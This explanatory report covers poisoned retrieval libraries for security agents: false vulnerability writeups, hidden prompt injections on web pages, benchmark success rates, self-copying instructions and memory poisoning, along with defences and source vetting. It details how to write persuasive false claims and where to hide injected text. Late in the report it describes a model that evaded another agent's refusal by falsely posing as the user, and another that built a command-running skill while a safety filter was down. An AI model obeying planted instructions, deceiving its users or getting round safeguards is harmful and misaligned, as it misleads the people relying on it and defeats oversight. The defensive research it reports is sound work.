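The agent rejected all three claims about well-documented flaws and adopted seven of the eight claims about newer ones. The exception was a claim about Redis, a widely used data store. An earlier model had adopted it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing how Redis isolates Lua scripts. Opus 4.6 had no information about the new flaw, but its information about Redis was enough to show that the supposed guard didn't fit. So the training cut-off doesn't fully determine which false claims a model adopts, and a false claim about a new flaw may be less likely to mislead a model when the program is familiar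 than when it is obscure.

With only 11 cases, the exact percentages mean little. Every rate is either 0% or 100%, and the paper doesn't report the number of runs behind each one. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance. The agent rejected four claims, including all three about well-documented flaws. If rejection were unrelated to how well documented a flaw was, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

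But the groups could have differed in more than documentation. For the newer CVEs, Park and colleagues deliberately chose claims that the CVE description couldn't settle. An agent working for a real company might have more than a description. For example, React, OpenSSL and Tika publish their source code, so an agent could download it and look for the supposed protection.

### The Verification Boundary

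Park and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Verification Boundary, which sorts claims by the evidence an agent could use to refute them. In their formula, c is the claim, S is the material the agent can inspect, such as source code and configuration files, and K is what the model learned in training:

L(c; S, K) = L1, if verifiable(c, S)

L(c; S, K) = L2, if not verifiable(c, S) but assessable(c, K)

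L(c; S, K) = L3, otherwise

"Verifiable" means that the material in S is enough to confirm or refute the claim. "Assessable" means that the model knows enough to judge reliably whether the claim is plausible. The three levels have names:

- **Code-verifiable (L1).** The answer is in the files. Agents adopted almost none of these claims.
- **Knowledge-verifiable (L2).** The files don't settle the matter, but a model might know better. The result varied between models, and newer ones did better.
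- **Runtime-dependent (L3).** The answer depends on outside components or on how the software behaves when it runs, and the model has no reliable knowledge of either. Agents adopted nearly all of these claims.

The level depends on the agent as well as the claim, so the stranger's sentence about a guard in Quillserve that is active by default could fall at any of three levels. If the agent has the source code and default configuration for the company's version, the claim is code-verifiable, because the agent can search for the guard and fail to find it. If the agent has no code but its model learned a lot about Quillserve in training, the claim is knowledge-verifiable, as with Redis. If Quillserve is a closed commercial product that few people write about, the claim is runtime-dependent.

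More training expands K, which moves some claims from the third level to the second, but it adds nothing to S. A model released next year will probably know about React2Shell and reject the false claim about it, but by then engineers will be asking about flaws that became public after that model's training ended.

The operator can expand S more directly by giving the agent the source code, the configuration and the exact version number. In the end-to-end tests, the agents had tools they could have used to find some of this themselves, but none checked a component's exact version or tested how it behaved.

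### How far to trust the three levels

The Verification Boundary fits the results very well, partly because Park and colleagues used those results to build it. They assigned the CVE levels using both the type of evidence available and the adoption they observed. The Redis claim became level two after Opus 4.6 rejected it. If a result can change a claim's level, the levels will always match the results. A fairer test would have people label new claims first and then check whether agents behave as predicted.

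The dh-47 challenge comes closest to an independent check, because the claim stayed the same and adoption changed once the agent had seen the contradicting code. It also shows that the labels are hard to apply consistently. Park and colleagues list dh-47 among their runtime-dependent challenges when they test mitigations, but by their own formula a claim that local code refutes belongs to level one.

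In some end-to-end tests, Park and colleagues withheld correct writeups. This is a reasonable way to imitate the first days after a disclosure, but it makes the results a poor guide to older flaws. Agents adopted the false claim less often when there was some competing evidence, and never when there was strong evidence against it.

The middle level may be less safe than its name suggests. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models on 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five could reliably answer unaided. When the models were shown a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer, they gave that answer more often than not. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the correct answer more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with downloadable weights.

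Across all the question sets in that study, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Gemini and the two downloadable models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. In a second set of tests, based on realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. None of these tests involved security, and Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instructions, which might have helped. But the results suggest that a claim should count as "assessable" only if the model has the right fact, uses it when a document confidently contradicts it, and reports the conflict to the user.

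In pilot tests, Park and colleagues found that agents more readily accepted writeups told in the first person, with precise made-up measurements and a complete alternative plan. They were also more receptive to writeups that named the correct approach and explained why it supposedly fails. These observations do not come from controlled comparisons, but *DenialRAG* supports the last one. It tested which parts of a single poisoned document mattered and found that explicitly denying the correct answer was central to the document's success.

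### Similar experiments on other security systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the Poisoned Playbooks experiment yet. The nearest parallel is *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that look up facts about a company's code in a knowledge graph, a database that records which functions call which. The researchers added a fictitious function that was supposed to clean user input, then asked the agents whether the code was protected against SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into that input. In all 269 valid trials, across nine models, the agent accepted that the protection existed.

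That figure depends heavily on the question. When the researchers instead asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The engineer asks directly whether an attacker can exploit the flaw in Quillserve, which is closer to the version where the models accepted more false claims. Acceptance also depended on the quality of the forgery. The same three models accepted none of the crudest fakes, 15% to 32% of those with reasonable names but a visible warning sign, and all of the competent ones.

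One model, GPT-5.1, never accepted the false function when the researchers pasted the data into the user's message, but always accepted it when a tool returned the data. A test that presents a poisoned page in the wrong format could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

The attacker in these trials could write to an internal database. That is far more access than a stranger publishing a writeup has, and agents may trust such a database more than a blog. So the 100% rate is not an estimate for public writeups. The trials are still relevant to writeups because they show that a well-made false statement about a protection can persuade many different models.

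*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested false claims on Google's Gemini 4, a current model, as it reviewed security alerts and decided which ones to close as harmless. Planted instructions to close an alert never worked, but cover stories sometimes did, such as a note that the operations team had authorised a suspicious program for an emergency repair. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attack cases without any manipulation. A first attempt at a cover story got it to close 17% of the rest, or about four more, and further attempts did not increase that number. A smaller Gemini model closed 22% of its remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight.

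These rates are well below the 100% that Park and colleagues found for newer CVEs. One likely reason is that the model could compare the cover story with other evidence about the same event, while there may be no other evidence to check a false page about a new flaw against. The samples are too small to show how much of the difference comes from the newer model.

A poisoned entry can do some damage without containing a false claim. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, tested small wording changes in a library of attack descriptions. Their system detects an attack on internet-connected devices, retrieves a description of that type of attack, and prompts ChatGPT-5 Thinking to explain the traffic and suggest countermeasures. They trained a small classifier to recognise attacks from their descriptions, swapped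 words for near-synonyms until the classifier got the attack wrong, and put the altered descriptions into the library.

Five substitutions, including "interface" for "port", were enough to weaken ChatGPT-5 Thinking's answer about port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The model still flagged the strange traffic and suggested sensible defences, but it connected the evidence less clearly to port scanning and no longer recommended a tool made to detect it. The researchers scored the answer 10 out of 10 before the substitutions and 8 after.

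Average scores fell on both collections of network traffic in the study by Ikbarieh and colleagues, who call the damage measurable but limited. The researchers' own average scores dropped by a little over one point, from 9.73 to 8.69 and from 9.67 to 8.43. Average scores from eight language models used as judges dropped less, from 9.85 to 9.23 and from 9.69 to 8.62.

Even that may overstate the effect of the poisoning. The study didn't compare it with harmless rewording, so any clumsy synonym might have lowered the score by a point. The researchers scored the answers themselves, and their printed template for the judges puts the pre-poisoning answer first, which could bias the scores. The attacker also has to overwrite existing entries, which someone who can only publish new pages can't do. The small effect does fit the Verification Boundary, because the question named the attack, and a model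 that already knows what port scanning is doesn't need an accurate description of it.

### Asking the agent to mark what it can't verify

Park and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, verification prompting, they told the agent to separate claims it could check against the available material from claims it couldn't. On five challenges where agents had adopted the false claims 100% of the time, this cut adoption to zero in four and to about zero in the fifth. The agents marked the false claims as unsupported and went back to a plan based on the source code.

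That is a striking result for a change in wording, but it depends on the agent having other evidence to check. In a challenge, the files contain a real flaw that the agent can find without the writeup. An agent with only a CVE description and a false page can mark the page as unverified but still not know whether the server is exposed. Even so, "I found a report of a guard but couldn't confirm it" is much better for the engineer than "the server is safe".

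The prompt's effect on accurate writeups is also unclear, since Park and colleagues report results only for poisoned ones. Many true statements about a new flaw are just as hard to verify, and an agent that set them all aside would get little from its library. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found this problem with a general prompt to challenge the first answer, which was useless because it produced alarms as often on genuine data as on poisoned data.

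A more specific question worked much better in their tests. When they named the fictitious function and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it, three models caught the forgery in 97% to 100% of trials with real tool use. But an operator would have to know which fact to ask about. Hardening the system's standing instructions had no effect. Verification prompting may have succeeded where hardening failed because of the available evidence, since Park and colleagues' agents had source code to consult.

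### Retrieving more than one source

In the second defence, the agent retrieves several documents and compares them. Park and colleagues report that this substantially reduced adoption when the library held a correct writeup competing with the poisoned one, but they give no figures. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that letting agents cross-check the graph against another data source cut acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model.

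The second source has to contain something that contradicts the claim. In one of the follow-up tests, an agent searched the company's work records for the fictitious function and found no mention of it. The agent kept its original conclusion, reasoning that not every code change gets recorded. An agent could easily make the same excuse for Quillserve, since a vendor's manual might well leave out an internal guard.

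If no correct page exists, retrieving more documents returns copies of the false claim or pages that don't mention it. The voting defences tested on trivia questions fail in the same situation. An attacker could strengthen the false claim by publishing several pages that agree, or by imitating the style of a vendor's advisory. Park and colleagues mention both possibilities but didn't test them.

Both defences are therefore weakest in the first days after a disclosure, when an agent most needs outside information. Park and colleagues recommend treating any plan that depends on one unverified claim as provisional, and looking for more evidence or asking a person before acting on it.

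### Testing the claim

An agent could avoid much of this by setting up its own copy of Quillserve with the default settings, trying the attack and seeing whether anything stops it. A successful test moves the claim about the guard from the third level to the first, because the agent can then inspect the result.

This was already feasible before Park and colleagues' study. The pipeline in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) builds isolated containers from CVE descriptions and related material, then runs attacks inside them, even for some flaws with no public exploit. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) splits the work among several agents. One of them checks for shortcuts, such as a mock version of the program or a vulnerability that another agent added to make the exploit succeed.

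Those shortcuts matter because a bad test can be as misleading as a bad writeup. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, re-examined the 102 test cases from the first of these pipelines and reran 30 tests that had signalled success, this time on software with the fix installed. They should all have failed, but 20 still signalled success. One of them was meant to reproduce a flaw in OpenSSL but crashed the program by passing it an empty value, which would crash any version.

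The number of faulty tests is probably somewhat lower than 20, because a few of the supposedly fixed systems came from outdated software sources that lacked the fix. Even so, the built-in success checks were nearly useless. They correctly identified 60% of the vulnerable cases and 45% of the fixed ones. If a program had a 50% chance of being vulnerable, a positive result would raise that to only about 52%, and a negative result would lower it to about 47%. These tests all came from one set built with older models, so current agents may do much better.

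To test Quillserve usefully, the agent would need to compare the default settings with a patched version, where the attack should fail, and with a setup that everyone agrees is vulnerable, where it should succeed. The second comparison matters more for the stranger's claim, because a broken exploit fails against the default settings whether or not a guard exists. Without that comparison, the failure would seem to confirm the claim. The stranger could even deliberately include a broken exploit in the writeup.

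The agent also needs to control the system it tests. *AgentTrap* (2026) points out that an agent attacking a remote service learns about it mainly from its responses, which the service's operator can fake. That risk mostly disappears if the agent tests its own copy of the service.

Golinelli and colleagues studied agents that could check everything they read against a live target. They built 11 web challenges and planted false cues in the pages, such as links to fake administration areas and messages confirming a wrong answer. The correct solution never changed, and agents could use a separate service to check whether a flag was right. Among agents that still found the flag, the false cues typically added about 20 turns and 2,000 reasoning tokens.

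Some agents often failed to recover after following a false claim. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, typically solved half to two-thirds fewer challenges when given the two most damaging kinds of cue. It solved 65% of the challenges when it avoided the decoys and 28% when it followed them. DeepSeek-V4 Flash followed decoys more often but solved about as many challenges either way, 87% when it followed them and 85% when it didn't. It tried a decoy, found nothing and moved on after a few steps, while GPT-OSS kept pursuing it. The figures are rough, because each combination had five trials and there were no significance tests, but they suggest that being able to test a claim helps only if the agent drops it when it keeps failing.

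Another obstacle is the time it takes to check a claim. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analysed 300 runs in which an agent searched open-source projects for unknown flaws. Checking a suspected flaw took about 11 times as long as proposing it, and the agent abandoned 63% of the checks it started. When the researchers planted harmless code that looked vulnerable, five models found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws on the same budget. An agent warned about the decoys still found 37% fewer.

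Checking one claim about one known flaw should take much less work than searching a whole project, and today's agents can work on a task for far longer than those of a year ago. Getting them to start a test may be harder. Park and colleagues' agents had tools and a reason to doubt the page, but none ran a test. Verification prompting could be extended to require a test of important claims whenever one is possible, but Park and colleagues didn't try this.

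Agents won't be able to test some claims, for instance because the software needs a licence or special hardware. The system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) runs a sandboxed test when it can, and otherwise lists the unresolved conditions in its report and keeps its conclusion cautious. For Quillserve, an agent following this approach would report the flaw as real and the guard as unconfirmed, which gives the company no reason to delay the patch.

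## Instructions hidden or quoted in retrieved pages, and how they spread

Unlike a false writeup, which the model only has to accept as true, a planted instruction works only if the model follows it. In some tests, the best models now resist nearly all planted instructions, but in others, attackers who practise against earlier models still often succeed. Security collections pose an added difficulty because legitimate pages about attacks quote the same kind of text that attackers plant.

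### Why a page can look like a command

A fetched page and the engineer's request reach the model in one sequence of tokens, so the model has to judge which sentences are commands to obey. Developers train models to give fetched text less authority than a user's request, but writeups make the judgement harder because they are full of instructions, typically to send a certain request, run a script and look for a certain reply. An engineer who asks an agent to reproduce the Quillserve flaw wants it to follow those steps, so the agent can't ignore every instruction on the page. An added line telling the model to install a small helper program first would look like an ordinary step, whereas one telling it to drop the task and write a story would stand out.

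Most instructions planted on the web are conspicuous. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected more than 15,000 of them. Of these, 99% were intended to replace the model's task outright, and 43% used language meant to free the model from its usual rules.

Publishers can hide such text in several places. HTML comments are notes in the page's source that browsers don't display. Metadata includes the page title, the preview shown when someone shares a link, and structured data that describes the page to search engines. HTTP headers are lines of information that a server sends before the page. Styling can also hide an instruction in the body of the page by giving it the same colour as the background, shrinking it to almost nothing or covering it with something else.

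Hiding an instruction stops visitors from noticing and reporting it, but can also keep it from reaching the agent. A pipeline that stores only the article usually discards headers and comments. Text hidden with styling is more likely to survive, because it sits in ordinary page elements and many extractors don't render the page as a browser would.

The site also determines which of these places are available. A blog's owner can use all of them. Someone posting on GitHub can't set the site's headers but can put a comment in a repository's description file. GitHub doesn't show the comment on the formatted page, but an agent that reads the raw file receives it.

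### Two scans of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Google used software to find well-known phrases and its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page. People then reviewed the results.

Many of the instructions Google found were fairly harmless. Some authors wanted to change a chatbot's tone as a prank, and others asked for extra context in AI summaries. Businesses used instructions to promote themselves over their competitors. Text on one site was meant to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thinks most of the authors were experimenting or joking. It saw no significant use of the more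 advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either, but they saw the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling.

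Khodayari and colleagues give the counts that Google left out. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected to the internet. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 total matches as instructions to AI systems.

Common Crawl gives a better idea of how common these instructions are than the other two services, which supplied only pages that already matched. Of its 27,860 matches, 12,075 were confirmed, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000, which is a minimum because the search would miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and text in images.

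The combined total of 2,042 hosts probably overstates how many people are doing this. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of them. A header named X-LLM appears on 1,017, so these are probably the same hosts, and one operator or one shared configuration may be responsible for about half of the total. Across the whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. This repetition could come from organised tooling, as Forcepoint suspects, but people also copy phrases from each other.

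The aims of the instructions resemble those in Google's scan. Khodayari and colleagues allowed an instruction to have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Another 2,632 had no clear purpose beyond overriding the task. The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to get an agent to run or output a command, such as one that deletes a database. None of the categories involves misleading a security investigation.

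Site operators placed about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Comments and other visitor contributions accounted for less than 2%, so instructions planted beneath other people's articles seem to be rare so far.

About 70% of all the instructions sat where browsers never display text, including 51% in HTTP headers. A system that indexes only page text would therefore never receive most of them. The 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements are more relevant to such a system. The researchers could determine the visibility of 2,939 of these and classed 92% of those as hidden.

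The 92% figure is probably too high. The test counts text as hidden if its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, but many people can read text below that. It also counts text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor may reach by scrolling.

Many of these instructions stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for most of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an instruction. Others disappear quickly. About a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone when the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026.

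### What happens when a model reads one

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the instructions that people have actually planted. They picked 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text without the HTML, the HTML itself, the full server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it.

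| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text obeyed the instructions 8.0% of the time, the highest rate for any group of models. The other groups obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time on the same text.

The researchers attribute the difference to structure. HTML gives the model clues because it includes the styling or markup that hides an instruction, while in plain text the same instruction looks like any other sentence. Failed runs, mostly caused by pages too long for the model, don't account for the difference, since excluding them raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4% and runs on the snapshots rarely failed.

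Conversion can also remove the instruction before the model sees it, which makes the rates harder to interpret. Plain text from a page doesn't include its HTTP headers, and a snapshot may leave out elements that a browser wouldn't display. The models might have obeyed more often if every version had contained the instruction. The counts are also small, with 81 successes in 5,200 runs.

Retrieval systems usually pass pages to the model as plain text, the format in which models most often obeyed embedded instructions. Sending full HTML would take up far more of the context. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. An operator could render each page during collection and remove or flag text that visitors can't see. This would keep the benefit of the HTML structure without sending all of it to the model, but it wouldn't help with instructions that are visible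 to visitors.

The proprietary models pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of runs, and the small models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### When a security page only quotes an attack

Google's first searches for planted instructions returned an overwhelming number of false positives. Most of the matches were in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about such instructions, and Google's example is teaching material on GitHub. An operator building a library for a security agent would want many of these pages.

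The counts from Khodayari and colleagues give a rough idea of how badly a keyword filter would do. Filtering their part of Common Crawl with their list of phrases would have removed 20,350 pages, 10,674 of which had no confirmed instruction. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 714 had no confirmed instruction.

In page text alone, only about 30% of the Common Crawl matches were real instructions. The overall share was higher because the researchers counted all 5,408 matches in HTTP headers as genuine, since such a phrase has no normal reason to be there. The share would probably be even lower in a security library, where much of the writing is about attacks.

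A trained detector can do better than a list of phrases but faces the same imbalance. Rai's small model wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. If it had the same error rate on a general crawl where one page in 124,000 contained an instruction, it would raise about 3,200 false alarms for every real case. Instructions may be more common in a library that attackers target, but the harmless pages there also look more like attacks.

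Both research teams had to use the surrounding context to tell quoted instructions from live ones. Gemini checked whether the text belonged to the page's narrative. Khodayari and colleagues examined 1,000 characters around each match, the HTML element, the page's topic and whether the text was visible, to decide whether the passage functioned as an instruction to an AI system or only described, quoted or explained one.

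Extraction and chunking can remove much of the evidence that an instruction is only being quoted. If a tutorial says "attackers have hidden text like this in product reviews" and then gives the text, the retriever may return only the second part. It would be reasonable for a filter to flag that chunk, and a model might follow the instructions in it even though the tutorial included them only as an example.

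It makes more sense to judge the whole page before extraction and store the result with every chunk. The operator could also replace a quoted instruction with a short description, such as "an example that asks the model to reveal passwords", so the agent could still learn how the attack works. But someone writing a detection rule may need the exact wording, so the operator would have to keep the original where a person can look it up.

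Attackers can exploit any rule that allows quoted instructions. A stranger could write a useful tutorial with several examples in code blocks and make one of them a live instruction to the agent reading it. A rule that trusts code blocks or pages about security would let it through. Khodayari and colleagues labelled many matches in groups, partly by HTML tags and page topic. Grouping made such a large study possible, but it could have caused them to miss a page like this.

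### How often the leading models obey

Most instructions found in real pages are crude, so the rates above are weak evidence about a capable attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives detailed results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a newer version in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so these figures are one version old.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, built a benchmark with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. It uses 1,804 contest attacks that worked well across different models. The 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the attacker tries to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or destroying files. The attacks are fixed, so they don't adapt to the model under test.

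Attackers who targeted Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These comparisons appear in Anthropic's own document, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the other models may have had extra safeguards that the Claude models lacked. Of the three settings, tool use is the closest to reading retrieved pages, and the success rate against Fable 5.1 in that setting was 0.0% even with 15 attempts.

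Other tests used attack methods developed against earlier Claude models. For the coding tests, Gray Swan used Shade, its automated attacker that learns by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The browser attacks came from testing against Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
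|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The added safeguards are probes that flag suspected instructions in tool output. For browsing, the safeguards also include a check on the actions the agent tries to take.

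In both coding tests, attacks succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request. Fable 5.1's software passes requests to that model when a filter detects possible cyberattack material. In the stronger test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

This arrangement could be a particular problem for security teams. Their ordinary work is full of exploit code and attack descriptions, so the older model may often be the one reading the stranger's page. The fixed benchmark is more reassuring, because attacks there rarely succeeded against either model, and the rates were about equal. The 2,826 failures don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter may have sent the requests with stronger attacks to the older model.

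Which of these rates best fits someone who publishes a poisoned page is debatable, but the rate for a determined attacker probably lies between the single-attempt figure for fixed attacks and the 56.87%. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. The stranger does have less information about the company's agent than Shade has, but anyone can practise privately on a publicly available model, try hundreds of versions and publish only the best one.

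More attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt, the success rate would have reached about 96% after 16. The gap suggests some scenarios were much harder to break than others. A success rate of zero may also not last when the attacker improves. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but the later Opus 4.8 let many through once the Shade attacker had trained for longer.

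Tests by outside companies also find weaknesses in other leading models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every provider it tested, during office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. But the developers also describe the problem as ongoing. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it isn't the kind of problem a company solves and leaves behind.

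### From one agent's output to another agent's evidence

A poisoned page can keep causing harm through what agents write about it. Suppose the company's agent reads the stranger's writeup and files a note in the internal wiki saying that a default guard protects Quillserve. The wiki's indexer then adds the note to the collection. A week later, another engineer asks whether the server needs an urgent patch. A second agent retrieves both the note and the writeup and reports that an internal assessment and a public analysis agree.

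The company now appears to have two sources for the claim, but both depend on the stranger. The first agent's note looks more trustworthy than the writeup because it is internal, recently dated and written in the company's style. If the agent used different words, a filter for duplicates won't connect the note to the writeup. If the agent left out the page's address, the second agent can't easily find out where the claim came from.

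An agent might also repeat the note's claim outside the company, in a customer report, a public blog post or a comment on a code repository, where other companies' collectors can find it. Their agents would then retrieve what looks like independent confirmation from a real security team. Labels that follow a claim into every text derived from it could prevent this, but only if every system that handles the text keeps them.

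False claims should spread this way more easily than instructions. A good summary is supposed to preserve a page's main claims, so an agent that summarizes the page well passes on the claim about the guard. It would normally leave out a planted instruction or describe it. To spread by itself, an instruction has to make the model write a working copy where another agent will read it.

A simple formula shows when a self-copying instruction would keep spreading:

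R = n × f × c

Each copy of an instruction produces an average of R = n × f × c new copies, where n is the average number of times agents read each copy, f is the share of those readings in which the model follows the instruction, and c is the share of those cases that leave a new working copy where other agents will find it. The chain tends to die out if R is below 1, and the number of copies tends to grow if R is above 1.

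Suppose agents read each copy 20 times and leave a new copy half the times they obey it. At the 0.1% success rate from the fixed benchmark, R is 0.01. At the 12.8% rate for the stronger Shade attacker with safeguards on, R is 1.28. Those tests didn't use self-copying instructions, which would probably succeed less often because the model has to reproduce the text as well as obey it. The example still shows why a success rate that looks tolerable for one agent could matter more when many agents read each other's output.

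### Experiments with memory and self-copying text

Some agents keep notes, usually called memory, between sessions. These notes can preserve a planted instruction after the original page has left the context. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a test assistant that could save notes. A planted instruction made the assistant store part of the attack, and the attack resumed when the assistant read its notes in a new session.

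*AgentPoison* (2024) measured how few bad records an attacker might need. It placed doctored examples in the memory or document collections of three agents, for driving, answering questions and handling health records. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average. But the attacker must be able to add records, and the attack takes effect only when a request contains a trigger phrase the attacker chose. A stranger who can only publish pages would first have to get an agent to save the poisoned text, and couldn't count on an engineer using the phrase.

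Greshake and colleagues also built an email assistant that followed an instruction in a message and forwarded the message to the user's contacts. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, extended the idea to assistants that use retrieval. An assistant stores an incoming message in its collection. When it later retrieves that message to help write a reply, the instruction makes the model include a copy of the instruction in the reply. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can repeat. Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, in email systems built for the experiment.

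These demonstrations used models that are now several generations old, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would succeed against current agents. The same chain could in principle run through security notes or published reports instead of email. People review some reports before publishing them and might notice a strange passage, but they would be less likely to notice a plausible false claim.

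Neither web scan reports an instruction that had copied itself from one agent's output to another's. Both were designed to find suspicious text on pages, not to trace copying between agents. The closest cases in the Khodayari study are instructions meant to influence what an agent publishes. In that collection, 346 instructions were to link to a website and 542 were to cite a particular source. Nearly all of the citation instructions came from one template on a single host. The scan found these attempts but doesn't show whether any agent obeyed them.

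Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found cases of agents writing instructions for later use, with no attacker involved. While a safety filter was down, a near-final version of the model created a script to run any command added to a certain text file. It saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that agents can load in later tasks. If a retrieved page influenced what an agent wrote in a skill, it could affect later sessions that never open the page.

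In another case, Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to post a code review, and that agent refused because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and wrote the request as if the user were speaking, falsely stating that the user had written the review. The user had only said "post". A separate check on the agent's actions blocked the command. Anthropic puts such behaviour at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

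## Vetting sources and keeping track of where text came from

Filters based on a page's wording have trouble catching well-written falsehoods, so operators also need controls based on who published a page and what has happened to it since. These controls can keep the stranger's writeup out of the index, or at least help the company find every note and report that repeats it. But they don't test whether a page is true, and the strictest ones exclude accurate pages as well as false ones.

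### Source lists and waiting periods

A source list names the places a collector may fetch from. An entry can cover a whole site if one organisation controls all of it, as with a vendor's security pages. On GitHub, where anyone can publish, the entry has to name an account or a repository. Listed sources also link to unlisted material, as the aggregators did with fake React2Shell exploits, so the collector shouldn't follow their links automatically.

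With a waiting period, the collector holds each new page for a set time before indexing it, so that other people can report the page and the site can remove it. GitHub usually takes down the repositories that VulnCheck flags within a week, so a seven-day wait would keep most of them out of the index. But it would also delay good pages by a week. The first working React2Shell exploit appeared on 4 December 2025 and would have entered the index on 11 December, after the surge in attacks that Trend Micro recorded between 5 and 8 December.

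Waiting also does little against a false page that nobody reports. The stranger's writeup contains no malware and no obviously broken code, so it might stay up for months. An attacker could also publish a harmless page, let the collector admit it, and then change one sentence. To prevent this, the collector has to restart the wait whenever the text changes.

There is little evidence on how well such controls work. Poisoning attacks are the largest topic in the literature that Mu and colleagues surveyed, at 28.4%, while general defence frameworks make up 14.9%. The dates of real disclosures are a better guide for waiting periods than any published success rate.

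### What a strict list would miss

For *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya collected 19,572 GitHub repositories that each named one to ten CVEs. For 1,603 CVEs, a public exploit repository appeared at least a day before the official CVE record, and for another 561 it appeared on the same day. The median gap between a CVE record and its first exploit repository fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025.

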